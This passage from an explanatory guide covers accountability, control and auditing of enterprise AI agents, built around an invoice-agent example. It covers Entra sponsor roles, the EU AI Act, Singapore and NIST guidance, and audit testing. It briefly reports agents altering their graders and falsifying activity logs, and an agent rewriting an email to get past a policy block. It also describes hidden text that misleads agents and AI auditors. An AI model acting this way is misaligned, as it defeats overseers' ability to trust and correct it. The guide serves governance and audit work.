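2. Disable the identity of `invoice-agent`, and that of `bank-check` if it might also be at fault.
3. Cancel the tokens that both agents hold, or have the finance system reject them, because tokens can outlive the identity's access.
4. Use the logs to list everything the agents changed, then cancel draft 4471 and reverse any other wrong entries.

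An agent that is still running could draft a payment again after someone cancels it, so it is safer to disable the agent first. Disabling the agent is also safer than deleting it, because investigators may need its instructions and settings.

Stopping an agent can affect other work. Halting a run may leave a task half finished, and disabling an agent's identity stops every copy that shares it. If the agent uses an employee's account, disabling that account locks out the employee too. In November, Microsoft announced controls that can restrict a risky agent on an employee's device while the employee keeps their own access.

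An administrator may also be unable to stop every agent from one screen. At the launch in May, Microsoft said administrators would soon be able to start, stop and delete agents on AWS and Google Cloud. According to its documentation, what an administrator can do with an outside agent depends on what the other platform's interface supports. A company with agents on several platforms should test how to stop an agent on each platform before an emergency.

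If an action can't be undone, such as a payment the bank can't recover, the company has to contact the people affected. It also has to find another way to handle the morning's legitimate invoices, which will wait in the mailbox while the agent is off.

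## Who inside a company answers for an agent?

Someone at Maria's employer has to decide whether to switch off `invoice-agent`, and someone has to explain the £8,400 draft. Companies disagree about who that should be. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, asked 228 IT and security professionals who takes responsibility when an agent does something unintended. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 28% named security or IT teams, 25% developers or engineers, 18% business or product owners, and only 6% the employee who started the agent. Another 9% said several teams shared the responsibility, and 15% were unsure.

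The survey is better known for the 68% reported in a Cloud Security Alliance press release, *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026). The result was milder than the title suggests, since 32% said they could tell the two apart "very clearly" and the 68% is everyone else, including anyone who could do it fairly well. The survey also found that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

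### The candidates

Maria asked for the work and knows what a normal invoice looks like, so she can fairly answer for the task she gave the agent. But she didn't choose its model, instructions or permissions. Even experts may not control these. One of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that another team had set up the coding agent and probably picked the model. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper about agents in smaller companies, warns against using employees as "liability buffers" for poorly designed systems. When an email starts the agent, no employee has asked for the work.

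The finance department is a stronger candidate to answer for the agent. It benefits from the agent, and it knows the rule that a clerk must call a supplier before paying a new account. It would also answer for the same payments if clerks had drafted them by hand. *The Integrator Advantage* takes this view, saying that an agent may prepare an invoice check but finance still owns the booking and the payment. But a finance manager usually can't tell whether an access token grants too much access or whether last week's change to the agent's instructions was safe.

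The team that built the agent can tell, and only they can repair `bank-check`. But developers don't know which suppliers have really changed banks, and they often move to another project after the launch. If the company bought the agent, its developers work for someone else.

An identity team can see agents across the whole company and withdraw their access. Security operations, the team that handles alerts, may have staff on duty at night. Both teams serve every department, so neither can easily judge whether finance still needs a particular agent. Only 9% of the people in Baron's survey said the identity team had the main responsibility for how agents sign in and what they can reach, and another 9% said nobody clearly did.

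A risk or AI governance office can apply the same rules to all departments and refuse a dangerous agent that its users want. But it is far from the daily work and can be slow. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes interviews that AWS held with 154 executives at 128 organizations, some of which put work that takes days through reviews meant for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. AWS sells the tools for such experiments and would gain from faster approvals, but the problem is plausible, and it would lead to the unregistered agents that the office is meant to prevent.

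Internal audit is independent and can report problems to the board. But if it answered for the agent, the company would have nobody independent left to check the agent.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes a model for dividing duties like these. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include the current version, dated 8 July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, describes the lines in this way:

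- The first line is management and operational staff, who own the risks and run the controls every day.
- The second line is specialists in risk, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and makes no management decisions. It reports to the board so that managers can't suppress its findings.

The idea is older than the IIA's version. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* traces it to British financial firms, many of which had adopted "three lines of defence" by 2003. The IIA dropped the word "defence" in 2020. Protecht, which sells risk management software, finds no material change to the model in the 2026 text.

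The model does not mention invoice agents, but it can be applied to Maria's employer roughly like this:

| Role | Line | Duty in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Maria and the manager who approves payments | First | Give the agent suitable work and check its drafts |
| Finance department | First | Decide whether the agent should exist, and own the payments |
| Team that built the agent | First | Make `bank-check` work and repair it |
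| Identity team | First or second | Issue and withdraw access (first), or check how other teams grant it (second) |
| Security operations | First or second | Stop the agent (first), or check that other teams follow security rules (second) |
| Risk or AI governance office | Second | Set the conditions for approval and challenge finance's decisions |
| Internal audit | Third | Test whether all of this works |

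The identity and security teams appear in two lines because a team's line depends on the work it is doing. A security engineer who configures the gateway is running a control. If the same engineer later reviews whether the gateway is adequate, that review is not independent, whatever the engineer's job title.

### Why the people who run an agent should not audit it

Suppose the developer who wrote `bank-check` believes that a bank account is safe if the name on it matches the supplier's. The agent and the developer's test both check the name, so every test passes, even though a fraudster can open an account in a similar name. An outsider would be more likely to ask why nobody calls the supplier. The developer also has a personal interest in a good result and may be able to choose the sample or edit the logs.

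Finance has a similar conflict, since it wants its invoices processed cheaply. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in AI, compares the situation to banking, where traders do not settle their own trades. It applies the same principle to software, reporting that in July agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Having a second AI agent do the monitoring does not remove the problem, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor. Hidden text that misleads `invoice-agent` might also mislead an AI auditor that reads the same email.

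The IIA reports that 32% of 3,483 heads of internal audit were also responsible for their organization's risk management programme. If one of them approved the invoice agent in their risk role, their own audit staff would later have to judge that decision. The IIA asks for safeguards in such cases, but Protecht replies that safeguards do not resolve every concern about people reviewing their own work. Maria's employer could avoid the conflict by hiring an outside auditor for this one examination.

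Independent auditors may lack the technical knowledge to audit an agent. In a 2025 survey commissioned by Optro, which sells audit software, fewer than 30% of 213 internal audit leaders in North America and Europe felt confident auditing AI risks. An auditor without that knowledge can still ask the developers to explain the agent, as long as the auditor picks the payments to test and gets the records directly from the finance system.

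### Sponsors, owners and managers in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's scheme for Entra divides responsibility for one agent among three roles. In most surveys, an agent's "owner" means whoever answers for it. Entra calls that person the sponsor and uses "owner" for the technical administrator. Microsoft describes the roles as follows, with one correction from September 2026:

| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
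|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers for why the agent exists and whether it keeps its access | Runs the agent technically | Places the agent in the company's hierarchy |
| Who can hold the role | People and some kinds of group | People and programs | One person |
| Required? | Yes, at creation | No | No |
| Request access for the agent | Yes | Yes | Only for its linked user account |
| Change settings and credentials | No | Yes | No |
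| Disable the agent or delete it reversibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable or restore it | No | Yes | No |

Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could both enable and disable agents. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from Entra Diff, a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft corrected this on 4 September by removing the power to enable. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or an administrator to restore it.

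Microsoft's page defining the roles requires a sponsor for every agent identity and blueprint at creation, and its deployment guidance calls this "not optional". Owners and managers are always optional. The sponsor requirement does not extend to an agent's linked user account. An overview of Microsoft's governance features says that a company can assign sponsors after it creates an agent identity, which is compatible with the requirement if the overview means adding or replacing sponsors later.

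The requirement ensures that someone is named as sponsor, but it may be the wrong person. If an employee creates an agent through an application and doesn't name a sponsor, Entra normally makes that employee the sponsor. A developer could become responsible for the business purpose of an invoice agent just by creating it. One sponsor may also be responsible for several agents, because unpublished agents in the same Microsoft Foundry project share one identity.

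### New access, a night alert and a departure

Suppose the head of accounts payable sponsors `invoice-agent` and a developer owns it. The agent now needs to read purchase orders to compare them with invoices. In Entra, the company can put this permission in an access package, a bundle of permissions with its own approval rules. The sponsor, the owner or the agent itself can request the package, and the approvers named in its settings decide. The head of purchasing, who is responsible for the data, would be a sensible approver. If the sponsor both requested the package and approved the request, nobody else would review it. An administrator can also assign the package directly, so an auditor should look for access granted that way.

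If an agent's access has an end date, Entra emails the sponsor as the date approaches. The sponsor can ask for an extension, which may need a new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. Ending access by default is safer than extending it, but a sponsor who ignores the emails may find out only when the agent's work, such as matching invoices, stops.

Suppose an alert at two in the morning shows that an agent has drafted twelve payments to new bank accounts. Microsoft expects an agent's sponsor to help judge during an incident whether its behaviour is normal, but this agent's sponsor, the head of accounts payable, is asleep. The alert should go to security operations, where the person on duty needs the technical rights and advance permission to disable the agent. Disabling it over a false alarm would delay some invoices until morning, but waiting for the sponsor could cost much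 more if the agent can also release payments.

Suppose the person on duty disables the agent. In the morning, the head of accounts payable looks at the drafts and finds that twelve suppliers really have moved to a new bank. But the head can't restart the agent, so the developer or an administrator has to be available too.

The company could instead make a group the sponsor, which lets every member disable the agent. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* says that if a rule determines who is in the group, a change can take up to 24 hours to take effect. A manager added to such a group on Monday evening, when joining the night rota, might be unable to stop the agent until Tuesday.

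The harder case is when the sponsor leaves. Microsoft's governance overview says that sponsorship then passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. But according to the instructions for Microsoft's lifecycle workflows, the transfer depends on a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for people who change jobs or leave. Simform, a consultancy, advises companies to check that such a workflow exists and that the directory records a manager for each sponsor. It adds that Entra does not react on its own when a company disables a sponsor's account. Without the workflow, the invoice agent would keep running with a former employee as its sponsor.

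The workflow gives the agent a new sponsor, who may never have heard of it. *Who Can Say No?* notes that an agent stores the instruction it received but not the purpose behind it. If the old sponsor had set up the agent for a three-month backlog, the new one would have no way to know that the backlog had ended. Adding a short written purpose and an end date to the agent registry would solve this with little effort.

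Entra has another safeguard, in preview, for unused agents. Entra Diff reports that an administrator can turn on a policy that notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy would not catch `invoice-agent`, because supplier emails keep it active every day even if nobody is responsible for it.

### What the surveys show about ownership

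Companies that sell security or identity products for agents also paid for three other Cloud Security Alliance surveys. The Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports the survey that Token Security paid for. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) gives results from the second. Zenity funded the third. The Alliance describes that survey's method, but the ownership figure comes from a news site, Claw Times.

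| Sponsor | Responses and date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418, January 2026 | 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year; 21% had a formal process for retiring agents |
| Strata Identity | 285, September–October 2025 | 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments |
| Zenity | 445, September and November 2025 | 15% said that at least 76% of their agents had defined ownership |

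The 82% figure is the share of companies that discovered unknown agents over the past year, although the press release's title suggests that they have unknown agents now. *Who Can Say No?* describes these as agents that nobody had approved, but a department may have approved an agent that the security team didn't know about. A company that searches carefully will also discover more agents than one that never looks. The paper sensibly advises readers to treat the figure as rough.

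In the Aembit survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions, compared with Strata's figure of 28%. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. Strata's figure includes only companies that can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in every environment. The 25% who agreed strongly in the Aembit survey are close to Strata's result.

All these surveys rely on what IT and security staff believe about their own companies. Finance managers might give different answers about who owns the finance agents. The sponsors had reason to prefer alarming questions, and the sponsors of the Aembit, Token and Zenity surveys helped write the survey questions.

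Research without such a sponsor supports the general concern but gives no comparable percentages. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them. They also said that companies struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions. Many companies almost certainly have agents without a clear owner, but nobody has measured precisely how many.

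### Is one named person enough?

It helps to have one named person answer for an agent, because when a problem involves finance, IT and security, each department can otherwise assume that another is dealing with it. Entra allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent identity, but having that many may be no better than having none, since each sponsor can make the same assumption.

The case against making one person answer for an agent is that they can see very little of what it does. Suppose the head of accounts payable sponsors 20 agents that each take 500 actions a day. If they spend an hour a day checking actions, at a minute each, they will check 60 of 10,000, or 0.6%. With only one agent, they would still check just 12%. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that even one agent already does more than the person legally responsible for it can supervise. It cites research that finds the problem is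 worst when work is easy to do and hard to verify. For example, drafting a payment to a new account takes seconds, but checking it properly takes a phone call.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents in real time either. Many treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. The researchers suggest that small, quick tasks made live monitoring less necessary, and some developers still read every line of important code afterwards. The sample was small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. But these were experienced users checking their own agents' work, so a sponsor in another department would probably see less.

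Supervision may also loosen with time. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's data shows that new users let its coding agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Some of that trust may be deserved, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human review can become ineffective long before anything visibly fails. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a sponsor is in control.

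An agent needs one named sponsor, but only for the decisions that one person can make, which are whether the agent should exist, what it may do and when it should end. The company needs other named people to repair the agent, stop it at night and approve its access to data, and an auditor who does none of these things. The sponsor also needs a deputy, and enough authority to take the agent out of service when colleagues object.

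A limit on how many agents one person may sponsor would help, but it should depend on what the agents can do. Thirty agents that summarize meetings may be less work to supervise than one that drafts payments. Very short-lived agents need a different arrangement. In *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), Jai Dargan, who runs an identity company, notes that a quarterly review will miss an agent that exists for a minute. The sponsor of such agents can answer for the blueprint they are copied from, including the permissions that every copy receives and the rule that deletes each copy when its task ends.

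## What do laws and official standards require, and of whom?

A company can decide for itself who sponsors most of its agents, who repairs them and who may stop them at night. The law removes some of these choices when an agent helps decide something about a person, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Very few rules written for AI apply to an agent that pays suppliers, even though it can lose the company a great deal of money.

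### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on providers and deployers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* reproduces the definition of a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A vendor that sells a finished recruitment agent is normally its provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. An employer that builds the agent for its own use is both. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties that concern the model, not any particular agent.

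The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use a system's output within it. Maria's employer has its offices in London and Leeds, but the Act would probably apply if it used an AI system to rank applicants for a job in Dublin.

The duties on logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I). The rest have uses that the Act lists in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

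As of December 2026, these high-risk duties are law but do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in an amendment often called the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the main deadline. According to the National Law Review, the date for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The amendment did not pause the rest of the Act. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date stayed the same and that a new prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026.

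### Which company agents are high-risk

The Act classifies a system by its use, not by how independently it acts.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts payments to suppliers | No | Annex III does not list it |
| Checks a bank account for signs of fraud | No | The entry on credit scoring leaves out fraud detection |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
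| Books interviews with applicants a recruiter has chosen | Probably not | It is a narrow procedural task |
| Rates clerks on their speed and errors | Yes | Annex III lists the evaluation of workers |
| Scores individuals for credit | Yes | Annex III lists creditworthiness |

The Act's duties on logging and oversight therefore don't apply to `invoice-agent` or `bank-check`. They could apply to `invoice-agent` without any change to its code if finance managers had it use its records to rate how well each clerk handles drafts, because the company would then be using AI to evaluate workers.

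The interview-booking agent falls under an exception for systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their performance or reliability. A vendor would therefore struggle to use the exception for an agent that ranks applicants. A provider that relies on the exception must still register the system in an EU database, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendment reduced the information the provider must supply.

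### What the recruitment agent would need

If Maria's employer buys an agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants, the duties will divide like this from December 2027:

| Subject | Provider (the vendor) | Deployer (the employer) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system to record events automatically (Article 12) | Use those records to monitor it (Article 26) |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, for logs it controls (Article 19) | At least six months, for logs it controls (Article 26) |
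| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so (Article 26) |
| Problems | Correct the system and report serious incidents | Tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents |
| People affected | Give deployers instructions for use | Tell workers, their representatives and the people the decisions concern |

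The logs required by Article 12 are mainly meant to reveal risks and let the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article requires traceability suited to the system's purpose, but it lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A vendor could therefore argue that a list of rankings with dates and version numbers is enough. To find out why one applicant came 140th, an employer would also need the CV as the agent received it, the instructions and the model's output. The employer would be wise to ask for these in the contract.

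Some of Microsoft's agent records stay available for only 20 to 30 days, much less than the six-month minimum. That would be a problem for a recruitment agent if the records counted as the AI system's own logs, but it is uncertain whether all of them would. A sign-in log, for example, comes from the identity provider, not the AI system. Article 26, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, also limits the deployer's duty to logs "under their control". If a separate model developer holds the text of each call and deletes it after a month, the best evidence will be gone, but perhaps neither the employer nor the vendor will have broken the retention rule.

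Article 14 requires more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. X0PA, a company that sells AI agents for recruitment, describes a similar arrangement in a case study for Singapore's government. Recruiters decide whom to shortlist and whom to select. They see each applicant's score and the reasons for it, and they can override the score. X0PA also trains them to expect errors because its agents can misread unusual careers.

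This meets much of what Article 14 requires of a system's design, but a recruiter with 200 ranked applicants may simply accept the top ten. Companies will need evidence that their reviewers do more than that. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy association IAPP, warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove oversight. It suggests recording who reviews the system, what they may decide, what makes them step in and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It also finds that mid-sized companies usually have a retention policy but often can't show that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

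### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A company can easily do the last of these by accident with an agent. Many companies buy a general office agent that can read files and follow instructions. If someone in personnel tells it to read the CVs in a folder and rank the applicants, the agent has a purpose its vendor may never have intended, and the employer may have become the provider of a recruitment system. The employer would then have to design the logging and oversight, put the system through a conformity assessment and register it, among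 other duties. *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists a signed declaration of conformity and the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

Whether a change to an existing recruitment agent is substantial depends partly on whether the vendor planned for it. Switching to a setting that the vendor assessed in advance should not count as substantial. Replacing the model with one the vendor never tested might, because the new model could rank the same candidates differently.

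The original vendor must normally cooperate with the new provider and supply the information it needs. Steptoe notes that this duty does not apply if the vendor expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A single line in the product terms, such as a ban on use in hiring, could therefore leave an employer with all the provider's duties but without the vendor's documents.

### Singapore's framework

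Singapore's guidance covers both the invoice agent and the recruitment agent. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

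IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks companies to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, add technical controls and prepare the people who use it. It distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the firms that build agents, deployers and end users. Under the framework, the deploying company and the people who oversee the agent stay accountable. The framework divides the work inside the company among senior leaders, product teams, security staff and users.

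The framework's recommendations on identity cover much of what the finance log in Maria's case lacked. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, and the record should show whether it acted independently or for a particular person. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA's recommendation is weaker where it would let a company tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent instead of a person or department. A supervising agent can't be held responsible, so an investigator would have to follow the chain further to find someone who can.

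IMDA lists payments as an example of irreversible actions that should need human approval. It also suggests testing whether approval works, for example by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. If the manager who approves Maria's payments accepted 31 drafts in 40 seconds, the times alone would show that nobody had compared the bank accounts. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the agent makes few mistakes.

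The framework's case studies include a payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the head of personnel signs an authorization that sets which records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Protected hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent works only with reference numbers, so it can't copy a forged account number from an email into a payment. The drug company MSD, by default, confines each outside vendor's agents to that vendor's own platform. The companies described these controls themselves, and the framework offers them as illustrations, not as audited results.

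### Agents in regulated finance

Financial companies have to explain certain decisions whether or not an AI made them. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* what this meant for agents they deployed to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. One agent coordinated four others, which examined identity documents, fetched credit records, checked the rules on bank transfers and decided whether an applicant needed further verification.

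If hidden text in an applicant's document changed the outcome, the lender's letter would give the wrong reasons, and the lender would have broken the disclosure rule even if it never discovered the attack. The lender therefore needs a record of how each agent's answer affected the next. Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent frameworks they used produced such a record, so they had to record the messages between agents as well as the calls to the model.

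Internal audit, not simulated attacks, found the most serious problems. The agents had logged their tool calls, but nobody could match the calls to particular applicants. The agents had also followed an outdated policy and asked customers for checks that were no longer needed. A safeguard caused this error, because the agents had to keep using the old policy until a person approved the new one. Access reviewers also objected that the agents' service accounts had more permissions than any task justified, though nobody had misused the accounts.

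The team then made every tool call include the applicant's case number, which meant changing each tool's interface. It also withheld raw documents from the model and gave it only selected fields, with personal details removed or replaced by codes.

Before it used the agents, the lender handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two or three days over each. Afterwards, about four in five cases were finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week, so difficult cases may have become slower. These figures are round numbers from a single deployment, reported by the people who built the system. They don't show whether the agents' decisions were more accurate than the old ones.

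Guda and colleagues also prove that their final check passes a case only when the case's records satisfy five control rules. The proof assumes that every action goes through the checkpoint where the system records it and that every event carries the right case number. These are the things most likely to go wrong in practice. The study's account of EU law is based on a careful reading of the rules rather than experience applying them, since the agents worked in the United States.

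US financial supervision of agents is patchy. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk but left out generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained how the rule requiring lenders to give reasons for denying credit applies to AI. It withdrew that explanation in May 2025, but the rule remains in force. A bank's credit agent can therefore fall outside the main guidance on models and still have to comply with this older disclosure rule.

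FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, first treated agents as a separate subject in its 2026 oversight report. It suggests restricting what agents can do, and it holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. Under the EU's AI Act, financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor high-risk systems by following the governance rules they are already subject to. This avoids two overlapping sets of procedures, but it would do little for a bank whose existing controls can't distinguish an agent from a service account.

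### NIST's project on agent identity

The closest US equivalent to Singapore's guidance is a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST. It began with the February 2026 concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues ask questions instead of setting requirements. The questions about verifiable logs and links to a human authorization matter most in Maria's case. Others are about what information an agent's identity needs, whether that information should change with each task, and how a company can give an agent the least access it needs if nobody can fully predict its actions.

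The paper proposes to test existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, on agents that help office staff, handle security or develop software. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The centre plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built in its laboratories from commercial products. Companies could copy the examples but would not be required to.

Comments closed on 2 April after more than 600 formal responses. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes a submission from two industry coalitions, which want companies to be able to reconstruct a failure, assign responsibility for it and distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.

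The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments in an online resource hub. In an August blog post that drew on the comments, NIST warned about the problems it sees as most pressing: shared passwords, long-lived keys, broad permissions, agents that run under employees' own accounts and too much reliance on human approval. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October as the second post in the series.

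The work is far from finished, and a listing for a NIST talk on 10 November still described the laboratory project as "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, invites comments with no closing date. Auditors can take good questions from the concept paper, but it sets no requirements for companies to comply with.

The web page also uses the abbreviation "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". It describes the same business agents in nearly the same words, so the new name doesn't point to a more powerful kind of system. The concept paper still has "AI" in its title, so anyone searching NIST's site for guidance should try both terms.

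### Contracts and liability

A contract can settle which company bears a loss, but it usually can't change what the deployer owes to outsiders. If Maria's employer sent £8,400 to a fraudster, it would normally still owe the paper merchant that amount. It might then try to recover the money from the vendor whose agent approved the account. The result would depend on what the vendor promised, any limit on its liability and whether the employer could prove that the agent was at fault.

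IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts. It also recommends asking vendors for a separate credential for each agent and for logs of tool calls and access. If the vendor refuses, the deployer can choose another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small company that accepts a vendor's standard terms probably can't, so its main protection is to limit what the agent is allowed to do.

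Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, but some earlier disputes over automated systems offer guidance. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. Still, it would be odd if a company were responsible for what its software tells customers but not for the payments its software makes.

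Vendors may face claims as well. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to proceed with a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, because the employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring to its software. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

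EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a recruiter's formal approval might not protect an employer that nearly always follows its AI agent's ranking of applicants. This law already applies, so companies can't wait until December 2027 to consider it.

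The hardest legal questions are about what an agent "knew" or "intended", which can matter in disputes over mistakes and fraud. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in 2020, after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades and argued that the other side must have known they rested on a mistake. The court ruled against the platform. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, it looked at what the programmer knew when writing them. That approach would be hard to apply to `bank-check`, whose developer never chose the answer "details are fine" and might get a different answer if they ran it again.

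## How does an auditor test whether agents are under control?

After the £8,400 payment, the board of Maria's employer might ask internal audit to examine `invoice-agent`. The auditor could start by checking that a process exists, such as a written finance rule requiring a clerk to call a supplier before paying a new account. This check is quick, but it would miss a manager who approves payments when nobody has made the call. To learn whether the rule works, the auditor has to examine real payments and test the agent.

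This depends on having the right records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides an audit verdict into five parts: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. If even one field is missing, the auditor may be unable to tell whether a rule was broken. For example, if Maria's employer doesn't record phone calls to suppliers, an auditor can't tell from the traces whether a clerk called the paper merchant.

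### Scope and inventory

The auditor first writes down which agents, systems, dates and rules the audit covers. Here the audit covers `invoice-agent`, `bank-check`, the mailbox, the supplier file and the finance system over the past twelve months. If the auditor left out `bank-check` because another department runs it, the audit would miss the place where the check failed. The scope should also name who must supply the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping several agents' audit trails coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates them.

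Next, the auditor tests whether the agent registry is complete by comparing it with lists that the registry's managers don't control. Bills from model developers show which projects call a model, and the finance log shows which accounts drafted payments. Each agent on those lists should be in the registry with a sponsor who still works at the company. An account that drafted 300 payments last year and that nobody in finance recognizes would be a clear failure. The auditor also looks for registered agents that appear in no system's records, because they may be running somewhere the company doesn't monitor.

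### Permissions

To test permissions, the auditor compares what the agent is allowed to do, what it did during the year and what its written purpose requires. Suppose `invoice-agent` can read invoices, draft payments and edit the supplier file. It has never edited the file, and its purpose doesn't require it to. The auditor should report the permission to edit the file even though nobody has misused it, because it lets the agent change the account number that payments are checked against.

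Guda and colleagues found that an auditor in regulated finance may want proof that an agent could not have exceeded its mandate, which a record of good behaviour doesn't provide. The auditor can get this proof by having a test copy of the agent attempt a forbidden action, such as approving its own draft, and checking that the finance system's log shows a refusal. The auditor should also check permissions on several past dates. Tallam describes how permissions become outdated even without an attacker, as teams change and people reconfigure agents without reviewing what the agents can access.

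### Tracing a payment back to a person

The auditor then picks a sample of payments and traces each one back to a human authorization. The sample should come from the finance system or the bank statement, because the agent's traces omit any payment its software failed to log. For each payment, the auditor looks for the draft, the token, the run, the person or email that started the run, and the manager's approval. The payment passes if identifiers connect all of these, the approval names the account that received the money, and a record shows that someone called the supplier about any new account.

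A common failure is what *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the attribution gap, in which every agent involved had a valid identity but no system preserved the link between their actions and the task a person authorized. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that reconstructing this link by matching timestamps is guesswork, because retries and parallel agents mix the actions of different tasks in the same logs. The software therefore has to record each delegation as it happens.

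The auditor should also check for refused attempts before each successful action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who has only the final email can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

Even a complete chain of records doesn't show that a payment was correct. Guda and colleagues note that in their own system, a fully traceable case could still contain a wrong decision. The auditor of the invoice agent should therefore call some of the suppliers and ask whether they received the money.

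### The stop control and unapproved changes

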